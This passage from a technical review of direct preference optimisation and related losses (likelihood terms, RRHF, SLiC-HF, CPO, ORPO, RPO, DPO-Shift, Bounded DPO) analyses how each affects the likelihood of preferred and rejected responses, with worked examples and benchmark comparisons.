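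They also found that DPO nearly turns into SFT when the preferred responses are fixed and the model generates new rejected responses throughout training. The gradients of the log-probability average to zero over a model's own samples, because the probabilities must sum to one. So while the weights of the pairs are still close to one half, the push against the rejected responses has almost no average effect, leaving SFT on the preferred responses with a weak KL penalty. The preferred responses should therefore become more likely. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and plain SFT on the same preferred responses scored 35.8.

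Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, reached a different conclusion about quality. They removed all UltraFeedback responses from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and trained two Llama models on the rest. SFT on the preferred responses lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's benchmark average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. In a larger experiment, they took the starting model that Pan and colleagues had used and trained it to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting model matched Tülu 3, whose developers had used much stronger models to write and judge the responses.

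A theorem by Pan and colleagues helps explain how a model can surpass its training data. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the DPO optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

What counts is how much more often a response appears among the preferred ones than among the rejected ones. Take three made-up quality levels and β = 1:

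| Quality | Reference model | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | DPO optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| medium | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| high | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The preferred responses are worse on average than what the reference model writes, so SFT on them would make the model worse. DPO still makes high-quality responses more likely, because they are twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones. The average log-ratio of the preferred responses at the DPO optimum is −0.20, so the model improves partly by lowering their likelihood.

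A smaller β raises the ratio to a higher power and moves the model further in the same direction. Geng and colleagues reported an extreme example with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer before further training. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the number to 4.4. DPO that preferred answers with three headings to answers with two raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

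Geng and colleagues report that the quality gap is the main influence once the preferred response is not much worse than the model's own, while Pan and colleagues found that the gap had little effect. They used different measures, with Geng and colleagues averaging benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding, and Pan and colleagues relying mainly on AlpacaEval 2. The choice of rejected response can also matter more than Pan and colleagues suggest. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared 21 ways of picking pairs from many samples, and the best rejected response had a reward about two standard deviations below the average for its prompt.

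### How one pair affects another

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used 64 prompts to measure how training on some pairs changes the probabilities of responses in other pairs. GPT-4o wrote a preferred response, a rejected one and an unrelated one for each prompt, and the researchers created a fourth by rewording the preferred response.

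Kim and colleagues first took a single training step on one pair at a time, starting from the same model each time. The preferred response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the likelihood of an unrelated response barely changed. A reworded response also became more likely, although it was not in the training data. When they then took one step on all the pairs together, many of the preferred responses became less likely. They call this semantic spillover.

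The formula for a single step extends to this case. With a_i and b_i for the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses in pair i,

Δ log π_θ(y_w of pair i) ≈ C · Σ_j a_i · (a_j − b_j)

when all pairs have the same weight, as they do at the start of training. The term with j = i is the pair's effect on itself, and the other 63 come from other pairs. If the pair's own effect is +1 and each of the others contributes −0.05, the total is −2.15. This can happen when a preferred response resembles the rejected responses to other prompts, which is plausible if one model wrote them all.

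The experiment probably overstates the effect. The joint step, as written by Kim and colleagues, sums the gradients without dividing by the number of pairs. It is therefore also much longer than a step on one pair, and length alone can turn a small rise into a fall. Still, Tajwar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a toy problem with short sequences of made-up tokens. Under IPO, the preferred response became more likely with few prompts and less likely with many.

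Filtering by CHES does not address spillover, because the score compares only the two responses within a pair.

### When the preferred response should become more likely

The formula for the RLHF optimum gives an exact condition. The log-ratio at the optimum is r(x, y)/β − log Z(x), so a response should gain probability only if

r(x, y) > β · log Z(x)

Since Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, the right-hand side is a kind of average reward that gives extra weight to the best responses. It is never below the plain average, and it approaches the highest reward as β shrinks. In the three-response example it is 1.03 for β = 1 and 1.31 for β = 0.5, both above B's reward of 1.

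This threshold can be very high for samples from the model itself. If their rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold would be 1/(2β) above the average, or 5 standard deviations at β = 0.1. The best of 16 samples is typically only 1.8 standard deviations above the average. Real rewards are unlikely to follow a normal distribution that far from the average, but the calculation shows why being preferred to one other response is weak evidence that a response should become more likely. When both responses in a pair are poor, the preferred one should usually become less likely so that better responses outside the pair can become more likely.

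Some demonstrations are better than anything the model normally writes, such as a careful answer by an expert or a worked solution to a problem the model cannot solve. The reward of such a demonstration is above the threshold, and its likelihood has a lot of room to rise. If the likelihood falls, training is moving the model away from the best example it has.

Correct solutions that the model found itself should also become more likely, but only slightly. If the model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts and all correct solutions are equally good, raising their probabilities by the same factor can make each at most four times as likely, a gain of 1.4 in log-probability. A gain of 20 would mean the model was learning one particular wording. This limit matters for iterative training with a likelihood term, where the preferred responses are often the model's own correct solutions.

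Sometimes training should not change the likelihood of either response much. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives an example in which the preferred response has a reward of 0.95 and the rejected one 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1. If these were Bradley-Terry rewards, annotators would choose the preferred response 51% of the time. With one label per pair, DPO initially treats this near-tie the same way as a pair in which an expert's answer is preferred to a useless one. Distinguishing the two cases requires a score for each response, and some losses use these scores to set separate targets.

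## Adding a term that raises the preferred response

A developer who wants the preferred response to stay likely can reward its probability directly. The simplest remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred response to a preference loss:

L = L_preference − λ · log π_θ(y_w|x)

The number λ sets the strength of the added part, the likelihood term. If training now adds the same amount c to both log-probabilities, the loss falls by λc instead of staying the same. Take the earlier pair that starts at −100 and −105, with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05:

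| Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | DPO loss | DPO loss plus likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| −95 | −110 | 0.313 | 5.06 |
| −120 | −135 | 0.313 | 6.31 |
| −85 | −100 | 0.313 | 4.56 |

The loss is now highest where both responses have become less likely, as intended, but it is lowest where both have become more likely. The likelihood term contains only the preferred response, so making the rejected one more likely increases the loss only by narrowing the margin.

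### A constant push beside a fading one

The likelihood term adds λ to d_w, the weight on raising the preferred response, and leaves d_l alone. For DPO with the term, the weight ratio is therefore

d_w/d_l = 1 + λ/(β · σ(−βm))

As under CPO, the ratio grows during training because only the preference part of the gradient fades. At β = 0.1 it develops as follows:

| β times the margin | Ratio, λ = 0.05 | Ratio, λ = 0.005 |
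|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 75.7 | 8.5 |

With λ = 0.05, the weight ratio grows almost sixfold by the time β times the margin reaches 3. The preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only when the ratio is within a certain range. That range is wide enough to contain the sixfold growth only if the cosine between the two gradients is below about 0.42. If the gradients are more similar, the ratio must fall outside the range at some point. Above the range, both responses become more likely.

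A rise in the rejected response's log-probability can in turn stop the margin from growing. In the earlier example with two parameters, the margin stops growing at a ratio of 4, which a loss with λ = 0.05 reaches at a margin of about 16. If the gradients stayed the same, both log-probabilities would then rise at the same rate.

The right-hand column describes a term whose coefficient is 1 divided by the length of a 200-token response, so λ = 0.005. Dividing by length makes the term ten times weaker here than for a 20-token response, where λ = 0.05. The DPO part sums over all tokens and is not divided by length. Two papers that both report "a coefficient of 1" can therefore describe very different losses.

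### Ranking losses with a likelihood term

Likelihood terms are as old as DPO. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, proposed a method that takes several responses to each prompt, from any mixture of models and people, together with a reward for each. It scores response i by p_i, its average log-probability per token, and minimises

L_RRHF = Σ max(0, p_i − p_j) − log π_θ(y_best|x)

where the sum runs over all pairs in which response j has the higher reward, and y_best is the response with the highest reward of all. The ranking part has no required margin. Once the better response of a pair has the higher average, the pair stops contributing, and if every pair is in order, what remains is plain SFT on the best response.

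The likelihood term dominates the formula as printed, even on a pair in the wrong order, because it sums over tokens while the ranking part averages over them. For two responses of 100 tokens, d_w is 1.01 and d_l is 0.01, a ratio of 101. If both parts used averages, the ratio would be 2. *RRHF* reports that multiplying the ranking part by 10 or 100 gave worse results in preliminary tests. It also reports that the trained models' rewards came close to the highest rewards among the sampled responses, as one would expect from a loss that mostly imitates the best sample.

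SLiC-HF, whose hinge on the gap g stops at δ, has a similar second part:

L_SLiC-HF = max(0, δ − g) − λ · log π_θ(y_target|x)

The target can be a response other than the preferred one in the pair. Zhao and colleagues tried both the human-written summary from the SFT data and the best of eight samples from the SFT model. They wanted the term to keep the model close to its starting point, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, without holding a second copy of the model in memory. Earlier work had found that an explicit KL penalty performed about the same.

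The choice of target for the likelihood term made little difference. On Reddit posts, a ranking model preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 86.2% of the time with human-written targets and 85.5% with the best samples. The SFT model they started from scored 45.0%, and continued SFT on the best samples, without the hinge loss, raised this to 65.4%, so the comparison between responses accounted for about half of the total gain. The likelihood term did not reliably keep the model close to the SFT model. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human-labelled pairs written by other models, the summaries kept getting longer without levelling off.

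When Yuan and colleagues analysed gradient coupling, they treated SLiC-HF's target as the preferred response itself. Under that simplification, the weight ratio is 1 + λ while the hinge is active. Once the gap reaches δ, the loss stops pushing the rejected response down until the gap falls below δ again.

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024 for machine translation, replaces the hinge with DPO's logistic curve:

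L_CPO = −log σ(βg) − λ · log π_θ(y_w|x)

CPO leaves out the reference model, which amounts to assuming one that gives both responses the same probability. The weight ratio then depends on the gap g rather than the margin, so it can differ between pairs at the start of training. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a pair whose preferred response starts 30 ahead in log-probability has an initial ratio of 11.5, and CPO does little more than SFT on it. If the preferred response starts 30 behind, the ratio is 1.5. DPO with a likelihood term starts both pairs at a ratio of 2.

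The abbreviation needs care. "CPO" also stands for chain of preference optimisation, controllable preference optimisation and constrained policy optimisation, which are different methods.

### Repeated training on a model's own solutions

The best-known evidence for the likelihood term comes from mathematics. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat in rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, each round went as follows:

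1. The current model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems.
2. A program compared each final answer with the known one and sorted the solutions into correct and incorrect. The human-written solution joined the correct ones, so that no problem lacked a correct solution.
3. The researchers formed up to ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response.
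4. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO plus a likelihood term, using the model from the start of the round as the reference.

The likelihood term was the average negative log-probability per token, with a coefficient of 1, and β was 0.1. For a 200-token solution, these settings give the weak version in the right-hand column of the table above.

Accuracy on the GSM8K test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. Further rounds helped more than extra data, since one round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%. Part of the gain came from the model more reliably giving correct answers it could already find. When the most common answer among 32 samples was used, the starting model scored 70.7% and the final one 88.7%, a gain of 18 points instead of 26.

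For the first round, Pang and colleagues also trained with plain DPO on the same pairs and with SFT on the correct solutions. They repeated the comparison on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
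| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with likelihood term, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On both sets of maths problems, plain DPO did worse than imitating the correct solutions, and running SFT first did not help. The likelihood term therefore had to be present during preference training. On ARC-Challenge, the term helped much less.

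The log-probability curves for GSM8K fit the explanation that DPO fails by making correct solutions less likely. Under plain DPO, the log-probability of the preferred solutions fell, and it fell further when training started from the SFT model. With the likelihood term, the log-probability of the preferred solutions rose, while that of the rejected solutions fell. The margin widened in every run. So the weight ratio apparently stayed within the good range for most of the training, although it began near 1.1.

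On the other two tasks, the log-probabilities of the preferred responses barely rose under plain DPO, but they did not fall. Plain DPO still scored five points lower on MATH than DPO with the likelihood term, and a fall in the likelihood of correct solutions cannot explain that gap. The likelihood term may help in other ways, such as by supplying a steady training signal after the signal from the DPO term has faded.

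The probability of correct solutions that a model generated itself can rise only a little before training starts to favour one particular wording, but a likelihood term keeps pushing it up. The set-up of Pang and colleagues limited this risk because each problem contributed several correct solutions and training made at most about one and a half passes through the data (5,000 steps of 16 pairs).

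Pang and colleagues leave open whether the term is needed when the responses come from other models, and how it would perform on general instructions that have no clear best answer. In their data, both responses in each pair were already fairly likely under the model.

### DPO-Positive and its one-sided penalty

A likelihood term keeps pushing even when the preferred response is already far more likely than it was at the start. DPO-Positive, by Pal and colleagues, acts only when the response has lost probability. Pal and colleagues had noticed that DPO lowered the preferred log-probability on pairs that differ in only a few words. In the notation used here, the formula from Yuan and colleagues' table of losses becomes

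L_DPO-Positive = −log σ( βm − λ · max(0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_w|x)) )

(The table has a second logarithm around the reference log-probability, apparently by mistake.) The max is zero when the preferred response is at least as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, and the loss is then identical to DPO. If the response is less likely than that, the penalty grows with the shortfall.

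With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the loss stays at 0.313 for two outcomes in the first table, (−95, −110) and (−85, −100). At (−120, −135), the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 20, so the penalty of 1 cancels βm and the loss returns to its starting value of 0.693. DPO-Positive therefore discourages the collapse but does not favour the outcome where both responses rise.

Because the penalty sits inside the sigmoid, the same factor multiplies everything in the gradient. Let s be the whole expression in the outer brackets. While the penalty is active,

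d_w = (β + λ) · σ(−s) and d_l = β · σ(−s)

so the ratio is 1 + λ/β, or 1.5 at these values, however wide the margin becomes. Once the preferred response is back at its reference level, the ratio drops to 1. A ratio that never grows cannot drift out of the top of the good range, as the ratio of an ordinary likelihood term can. But a constant ratio also doesn't adapt, and 1.5 may be too low for a pair whose rejected response has a much larger gradient.

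A drawback of the shared factor is that DPO-Positive can nearly stop correcting a large fall in the preferred response's log-probability if the rejected response's has fallen much further. For example, if the preferred log-probability has fallen by 20 and the rejected one by 60, s is 3 and the upward weight on the preferred response is only 0.007. With an ordinary likelihood term and the same λ, the weight would be 0.052.

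In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries, DPO-Positive raised the log-probability of the preferred response, as did RRHF and SLiC-HF. DPO-Positive's increase is more than its one-sided design would suggest for a single pair, because above the reference level the loss is ordinary DPO, which lowered the preferred log-probability on the same data. Training on pairs still below their reference level may have also raised the preferred log-probability for other pairs, since all pairs share the same model parameters.

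### The odds ratio in ORPO

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in 2024, combines SFT and preference training in one stage and uses no reference model. Its score is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the response's average probability per token, more exactly the geometric mean. The average matters. A whole response has a probability so close to zero that its odds and its probability would be practically equal. The loss is

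L_ORPO = −log p_w − λ · log σ( log [p_w/(1 − p_w)] − log [p_l/(1 − p_l)] )

Here λ multiplies the preference part, so a smaller λ makes the likelihood term more dominant. If both responses have the same length and p is 0.5 for each, the weight ratio is 1 + 1/λ, which is 2 for λ = 1 and 11 for λ = 0.1.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, asked whether ORPO needs its separate likelihood term at all. They rewrote the odds-ratio part. Since σ(log A − log B) equals A/(A + B), inserting the two odds and multiplying out gives

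−log σ(…) = −log p_w − log(1 − p_l) + log [ p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w) ]

The first piece is a likelihood term on the preferred response, and the second penalises assigning a high likelihood to the rejected response. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the odds-ratio part already contains a likelihood term, which could make the explicit likelihood term redundant.

The algebra is right, but the third piece offsets the first. Compare two states of a model:

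| p_w | p_l | Likelihood piece | Rejected piece | Offsetting piece | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.511 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.511 |
| 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.299 | 0.223 | −1.012 | 0.511 |

(The first value in the second row is 0.2727 before rounding.) Both responses are much less likely in the second state, but the sum is the same because the odds-ratio part depends only on the difference between the two log-odds. The same kind of rewriting would produce a likelihood term in almost any pairwise loss. For example, −log σ(log p_w − log p_l) equals −log p_w + log(p_w + p_l), but there is no reason to expect that loss to keep the preferred response likely.

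Only ORPO's explicit likelihood term reliably favours making the preferred response more likely. A change in log p changes the log-odds by 1/(1 − p) times as much, so for responses of equal length, the gradient of the odds-ratio term weights the preferred response (1 − p_l)/(1 − p_w) times as heavily as the rejected one. When p_w is 0.60 and p_l is 0.50, this ratio is 1.25, which slightly favours raising the preferred response over lowering the rejected one. The ratio falls below 1 whenever the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order. With the two probabilities swapped, for example, it is 0.8, which favours lowering the rejected response.

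### A theoretical case for the term

Supporters of the likelihood term mostly justify it by its results, but Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derived it from a worst-case argument. They were addressing over-optimisation, in which training favours responses whose rewards have been overestimated. The risk is greatest for responses unlike any in the preference data.

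They start from a game. For any candidate model π, an imagined adversary chooses the reward function r that minimises

η · E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y_base) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + L_BT(r)

The response y comes from π, and y_base comes from a fixed baseline distribution. L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference data. It increases when the adversary contradicts the labels, so the adversary can lower the model's reward without raising L_BT much only where the data contain little information. The number η sets the weight of the model's reward in the adversary's objective. The developer then wants the model that does best against this adversary.

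Solving the game directly would be impractical, but under certain conditions one can let the adversary move first and the model respond. The best response to a fixed r is the familiar RLHF optimum, and its reward minus the KL penalty averages β log Z(x). The baseline's reward, written in DPO's form, is β log [π(y_base|x)/π_ref(y_base|x)] + β log Z(x). Subtracting it cancels Z(x) once more. Apart from a constant, what remains is

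L_DPO − ηβ · log π_θ(y_base|x)

averaged over prompts and baseline responses. If the baseline consists of the preferred responses in the data, this is DPO with a likelihood term of strength λ = ηβ. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation, or RPO.

The name is confusing because Pang and colleagues call their method iterative RPO, where R stands for "reasoning". The two losses are nearly the same. Lambert describes a different RPO, reward-aware preference optimisation, which builds a reward model's scores into the loss.

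A small example from Liu and colleagues shows what the term adds. Three possible responses, a, b and c, have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data consist of one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c, so a model that gives response c half the time can still minimise the loss. With the likelihood term, the only minimum gives a all the probability.

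The theorem behind the method bounds how far the resulting model can fall short, in true reward, of any comparison model that the data cover well. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N preference pairs, apart from logarithmic factors. It rests on several assumptions:

- People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward is bounded and belongs to the class of reward functions under consideration.
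- That class is not too complex, and the preference data cover the comparison model's responses. The data need not cover everything else.
- The class of reward functions is compact and regular enough to let the two players swap turns. A convex class satisfies the second requirement, but the rewards that a neural network can represent need not form one.
- Training finds the exact solution.

The last assumption limits what the theorem can explain about likelihood displacement, because gradient coupling is a property of training steps and the theorem concerns only the end point. The theorem also sets both η and β in proportion to 1/√N, so the likelihood term should weaken roughly as 1/N as the data grow. Developers normally choose λ by trial and error and do not scale it this way.

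More fundamentally, the argument is pessimistic by design about unfamiliar responses such as c. The loss would be the same if c were the best of the three responses instead of the worst, so training would still drive its probability to zero. This is sensible if mistakes on unfamiliar responses are serious, but not if the data contain mediocre responses and the model can already write better ones.

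Liu and colleagues trained two series of 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models. They report that the term made the probability of the preferred responses fall less and improved results over DPO on chat benchmarks.

### Imitating poor responses and raising rejected ones

The likelihood term is smallest when the model reproduces the distribution of the preferred responses. If those responses are worse than what the model can write, the term lowers the quality of the model's responses. In the earlier example with three quality levels, the DPO optimum raised the share of high-quality responses from 30% to 45%, although only 20% of the preferred responses were that good. Adding a likelihood term with λ = 0.5, which again gives a starting weight ratio of 2, brings the share at the optimum back to about 30%, even though all the labels are correct.

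The results for ORPO are similar. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, starting from a model that had already gone through SFT on the preferred responses. The model scored 13.4 on AlpacaEval 2 with ORPO's likelihood term and 24.1 with the odds-ratio part alone, close to DPO's 23.4. Leaving imitation of the preferred responses to the separate SFT stage was clearly better here than also keeping the term in the loss, whereas on GSM8K a separate SFT stage could not replace the term.

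Besides the task, the two experiments differ in their preferred responses, which were demonstrably correct and mostly the model's own on GSM8K but are merely better than an alternative in UltraFeedback. The likelihood term was also much stronger in the ORPO runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried values of λ up to 1, which keeps the weight ratio at about 2 or more when the two responses are similarly likely, compared with 1.1 for a long solution in Pang and colleagues' loss. The best λ for one-stage training and the best learning rate for training the SFT model with the term were both the highest they tried, so further tuning might have narrowed the gap.

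The likelihood term can also raise the likelihood of the rejected response, since the two responses often share wording and style. In Pang and colleagues' SFT runs on GSM8K, training only on correct solutions also made incorrect ones more likely, and the two log-probabilities stayed close together. When they used human-written solutions as the SFT data, the model's own correct solutions hardly gained any probability, and the gap between these and the incorrect ones was only slightly larger.

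DPO with the likelihood term avoided this on the same problems, because the DPO loss was still strong enough to lower the probability of the incorrect solutions. That protection weakens as the margin grows, which is a particular concern in safety training. In the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, an SFT term stopped DPO from making the models less safe, but filtering the pairs worked better. A developer who adds the term therefore has reason to track both the preferred and rejected log-probabilities, and to lower λ or stop training if both keep rising.

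## Limiting the push against the rejected response

A likelihood term raises the weight ratio by pushing the preferred response up harder. A loss can also raise the ratio by pushing the rejected response down less, which avoids constantly pulling the model towards text that may be mediocre. The case for this is strongest late in training, when the rejected response is already very unlikely.

### Pushing down what is already unlikely

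Once a model almost never writes a response, making it even rarer hardly changes the model's output. Yet the push is strongest on the least likely tokens, where the squeezing effect is also most severe. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.0499 and 0.0001, a step of one unit against the last token lowers its probability by only about 0.00008 but raises the first token's by 0.087, roughly a thousand times as much.

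The DPO weight σ(−βm) shrinks as the margin m grows, but it multiplies both the gradient term that raises the preferred response and the term that lowers the rejected one. If the rejected response's log-probability falls by 60 while the preferred one's stays the same, the weight at β = 0.1 is 0.0025, and the upward push on the preferred response has almost vanished too. A steep fall in the rejected response's log-probability can therefore bring the loss close to zero before the preferred response becomes any more likely.

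### What the push contributes

Removing the push altogether would leave only SFT on the preferred responses, and this often makes the rejected ones more likely too. In an experiment from *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), SFT on 6,615 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 60% to 66%. The correct answers became more likely, but the model didn't separate them sharply from the most likely wrong ones. Training that also used wrong answers as negative examples produced a sharper separation.

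*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when the push against rejected responses matters during DPO. Wang and colleagues trained models to the end and recorded their answers to held-out prompts. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and split the DPO gradient into the part that pushes up preferred responses and the part that pushes down rejected ones. For each part, they used an inner product of gradients to calculate whether a step would make the final answers more or less likely. The results closely matched the change they measured after an actual step.

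The results depended on the prompts. Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3 1.7B were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback after SFT. When Pythia was tested on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the upward push accounted for most of the change and the downward push had no clear effect. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which neither model saw during DPO, the upward push at first moved the model towards its final answers while the downward push moved it away. Later in training, these directions reversed.

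A step away from the final answers can still be useful. When Wang and colleagues removed the downward push early in training, the win rate fell, and it also fell when they removed the upward push late. They conclude that each half keeps the other in check. They then tried a schedule that shifts the emphasis during training:

L = 2(1 − λ_t) · L_up + 2λ_t · L_down

L_up and L_down are the two halves of the DPO loss, and λ_t rises linearly from 0 to 1 between two chosen steps, with λ_t = 1/2 giving ordinary DPO. The schedule achieved higher win rates than DPO on both models and on Llama 3 8B, with three runs each. It weakens the downward push early in training, although removing the push at that stage did harm. These findings are consistent only if a small downward push is useful early on and the full push is too strong.

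The method measures agreement with the answers that training eventually produced, whether or not those answers were good. Even so, the finding raises a problem for fading the push against rejected responses as they become unlikely, because they are most unlikely late in training, when that push shaped the answers to unfamiliar prompts.

### Shrinking the rejected score

The simplest change multiplies the rejected response's score by a constant. Write ℓ_w and ℓ_l for the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so that the DPO margin is ℓ_w − ℓ_l. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use the loss

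L_DPO-Shift = −log σ( β · (ℓ_w − f · ℓ_l) )

with f between 0 and 1. The weight ratio is 1/f, however wide the margin becomes: 1.05 for f = 0.95 and 2 for f = 0.5. In the earlier example with two parameters, where the good range runs from 1.6 to 2.5, f would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.63.

Adding the same amount c to both log-probabilities now changes the expression inside σ by β(1 − f)c, so with f below 1 the loss falls when both responses become more likely. With f above 1 the sign flips, and the loss can approach zero simply because both responses become less and less likely. This may explain why a run with f = 1.05 soon produced unreadable text.

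Yang, Jiang and colleagues compare one step of their loss, DPO-Shift, with one step of DPO. If a and b are the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities, DPO-Shift changes the preferred log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) · a·b, and the margin by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) · (a·b − ‖b‖²). They measured both quantities for Llama 3 8B after SFT, on test pairs from UltraFeedback. The first was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the second was negative for 81.7%. DPO-Shift therefore usually makes the preferred response more likely than DPO does, but with a smaller margin. On pairs where a·b is negative, the preferred response gains less than under DPO.

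A value of f close to 1 can already have a large effect on likelihood. With f = 0.95, the perplexity of preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower means more likely.) Answer quality changed much less. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10, the results included:

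| Setting | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |
| f falling from 1 to 0.95 | 6.61 | 6.94 |

Of the 16 settings tested, seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen, so a developer would have to search for a good one. The best gains are only about 0.2 points. DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons with DPO when f was close to 1, but the judge in those comparisons was also given the data set's reference answer and judged partly on how close each response came to it, which favours a method that makes the reference answers more likely. DPO-Shift's loss needs no extra computation.

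### Bounding the rejected probability

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trace the imbalance to the logarithm, which falls ever more steeply as a probability approaches zero. Their loss, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the trained model and the reference model:

π_mix(y_l|x) = λ · π_θ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l|x)

L_BDPO = −log σ( β · { ℓ_w − log [π_mix(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] } )

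However unlikely the rejected response becomes, the mixture never drops below (1 − λ) times the reference probability. With λ = 0.5, the rejected response can add at most log 2, or 0.69, to the margin, and the rest must come from the preferred response. The three outcomes that DPO cannot tell apart now have different losses (β = 0.1):

| Change, preferred | Change, rejected | DPO | DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 |
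|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | 0.313 | 0.348 | 0.449 |
| −20 | −30 | 0.313 | 0.576 | 2.066 |
| +15 | +5 | 0.313 | 0.281 | 0.295 |

Because Bounded DPO heavily penalises a fall in the probabilities of both responses, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability as long as the loss on the pair never rises above its starting value of 0.693. With λ = 0.5, its log-probability can fall by at most 0.69. Cho and colleagues prove this bound for a single pair whose loss falls at every step. In ordinary training, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises above its starting value, and the bound does not cover those pairs.

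For whole responses the bound takes effect almost at once. The weight ratio is

d_w/d_l = 1 + [(1 − λ)/λ] · e^(−ℓ_l)

With λ = 0.5, this is 2 at the start and 149 once the rejected log-probability has fallen by 5. A fall of 5 spread over 200 tokens lowers each token's probability only from 0.50 to 0.49. After that, Bounded DPO is close to SFT on the preferred response, with a weight that fades as that response becomes more likely. The push against the rejected response returns if its probability climbs back towards the reference level. This helps prevent both responses from becoming more likely together, which a likelihood term can cause.

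Cho and colleagues tested instruction following with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, and maths with GSM8K:

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

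Bounded DPO came first in every column of the table, and on the smaller model it beat DPO at every λ tested. However, each configuration was run only once, and the sampling error of a score on 541 prompts is nearly two points, about the size of the gains on IFEval. λ = 0.5 was also the best value on the same benchmarks as those in the table. The loss adds one setting to tune and uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO.

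### Fading the push at low probability

DPO-Shift treats a rejected response that the model often writes in the same way as one it has almost abandoned. The loss in *Gradient-Gated DPO* replaces the constant f with a gate g that depends on the rejected response's current probability:

L_Gate = −log σ( β · (ℓ_w − g · ℓ_l) ), where g = σ( α · (s − τ) )

Here s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The default settings are α = 50 and τ = 0.10. The gate g falls from 0.99 at s = 0.2 to 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.08 at s = 0.05, so the weight ratio, 1/g, rises from about 1 to 13. Training treats g as a constant in the gradient, so it doesn't push the model to change the gate itself. A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, to detect a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise ordinary text. With its default threshold of 0.005, the gate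 never drops below 0.44.

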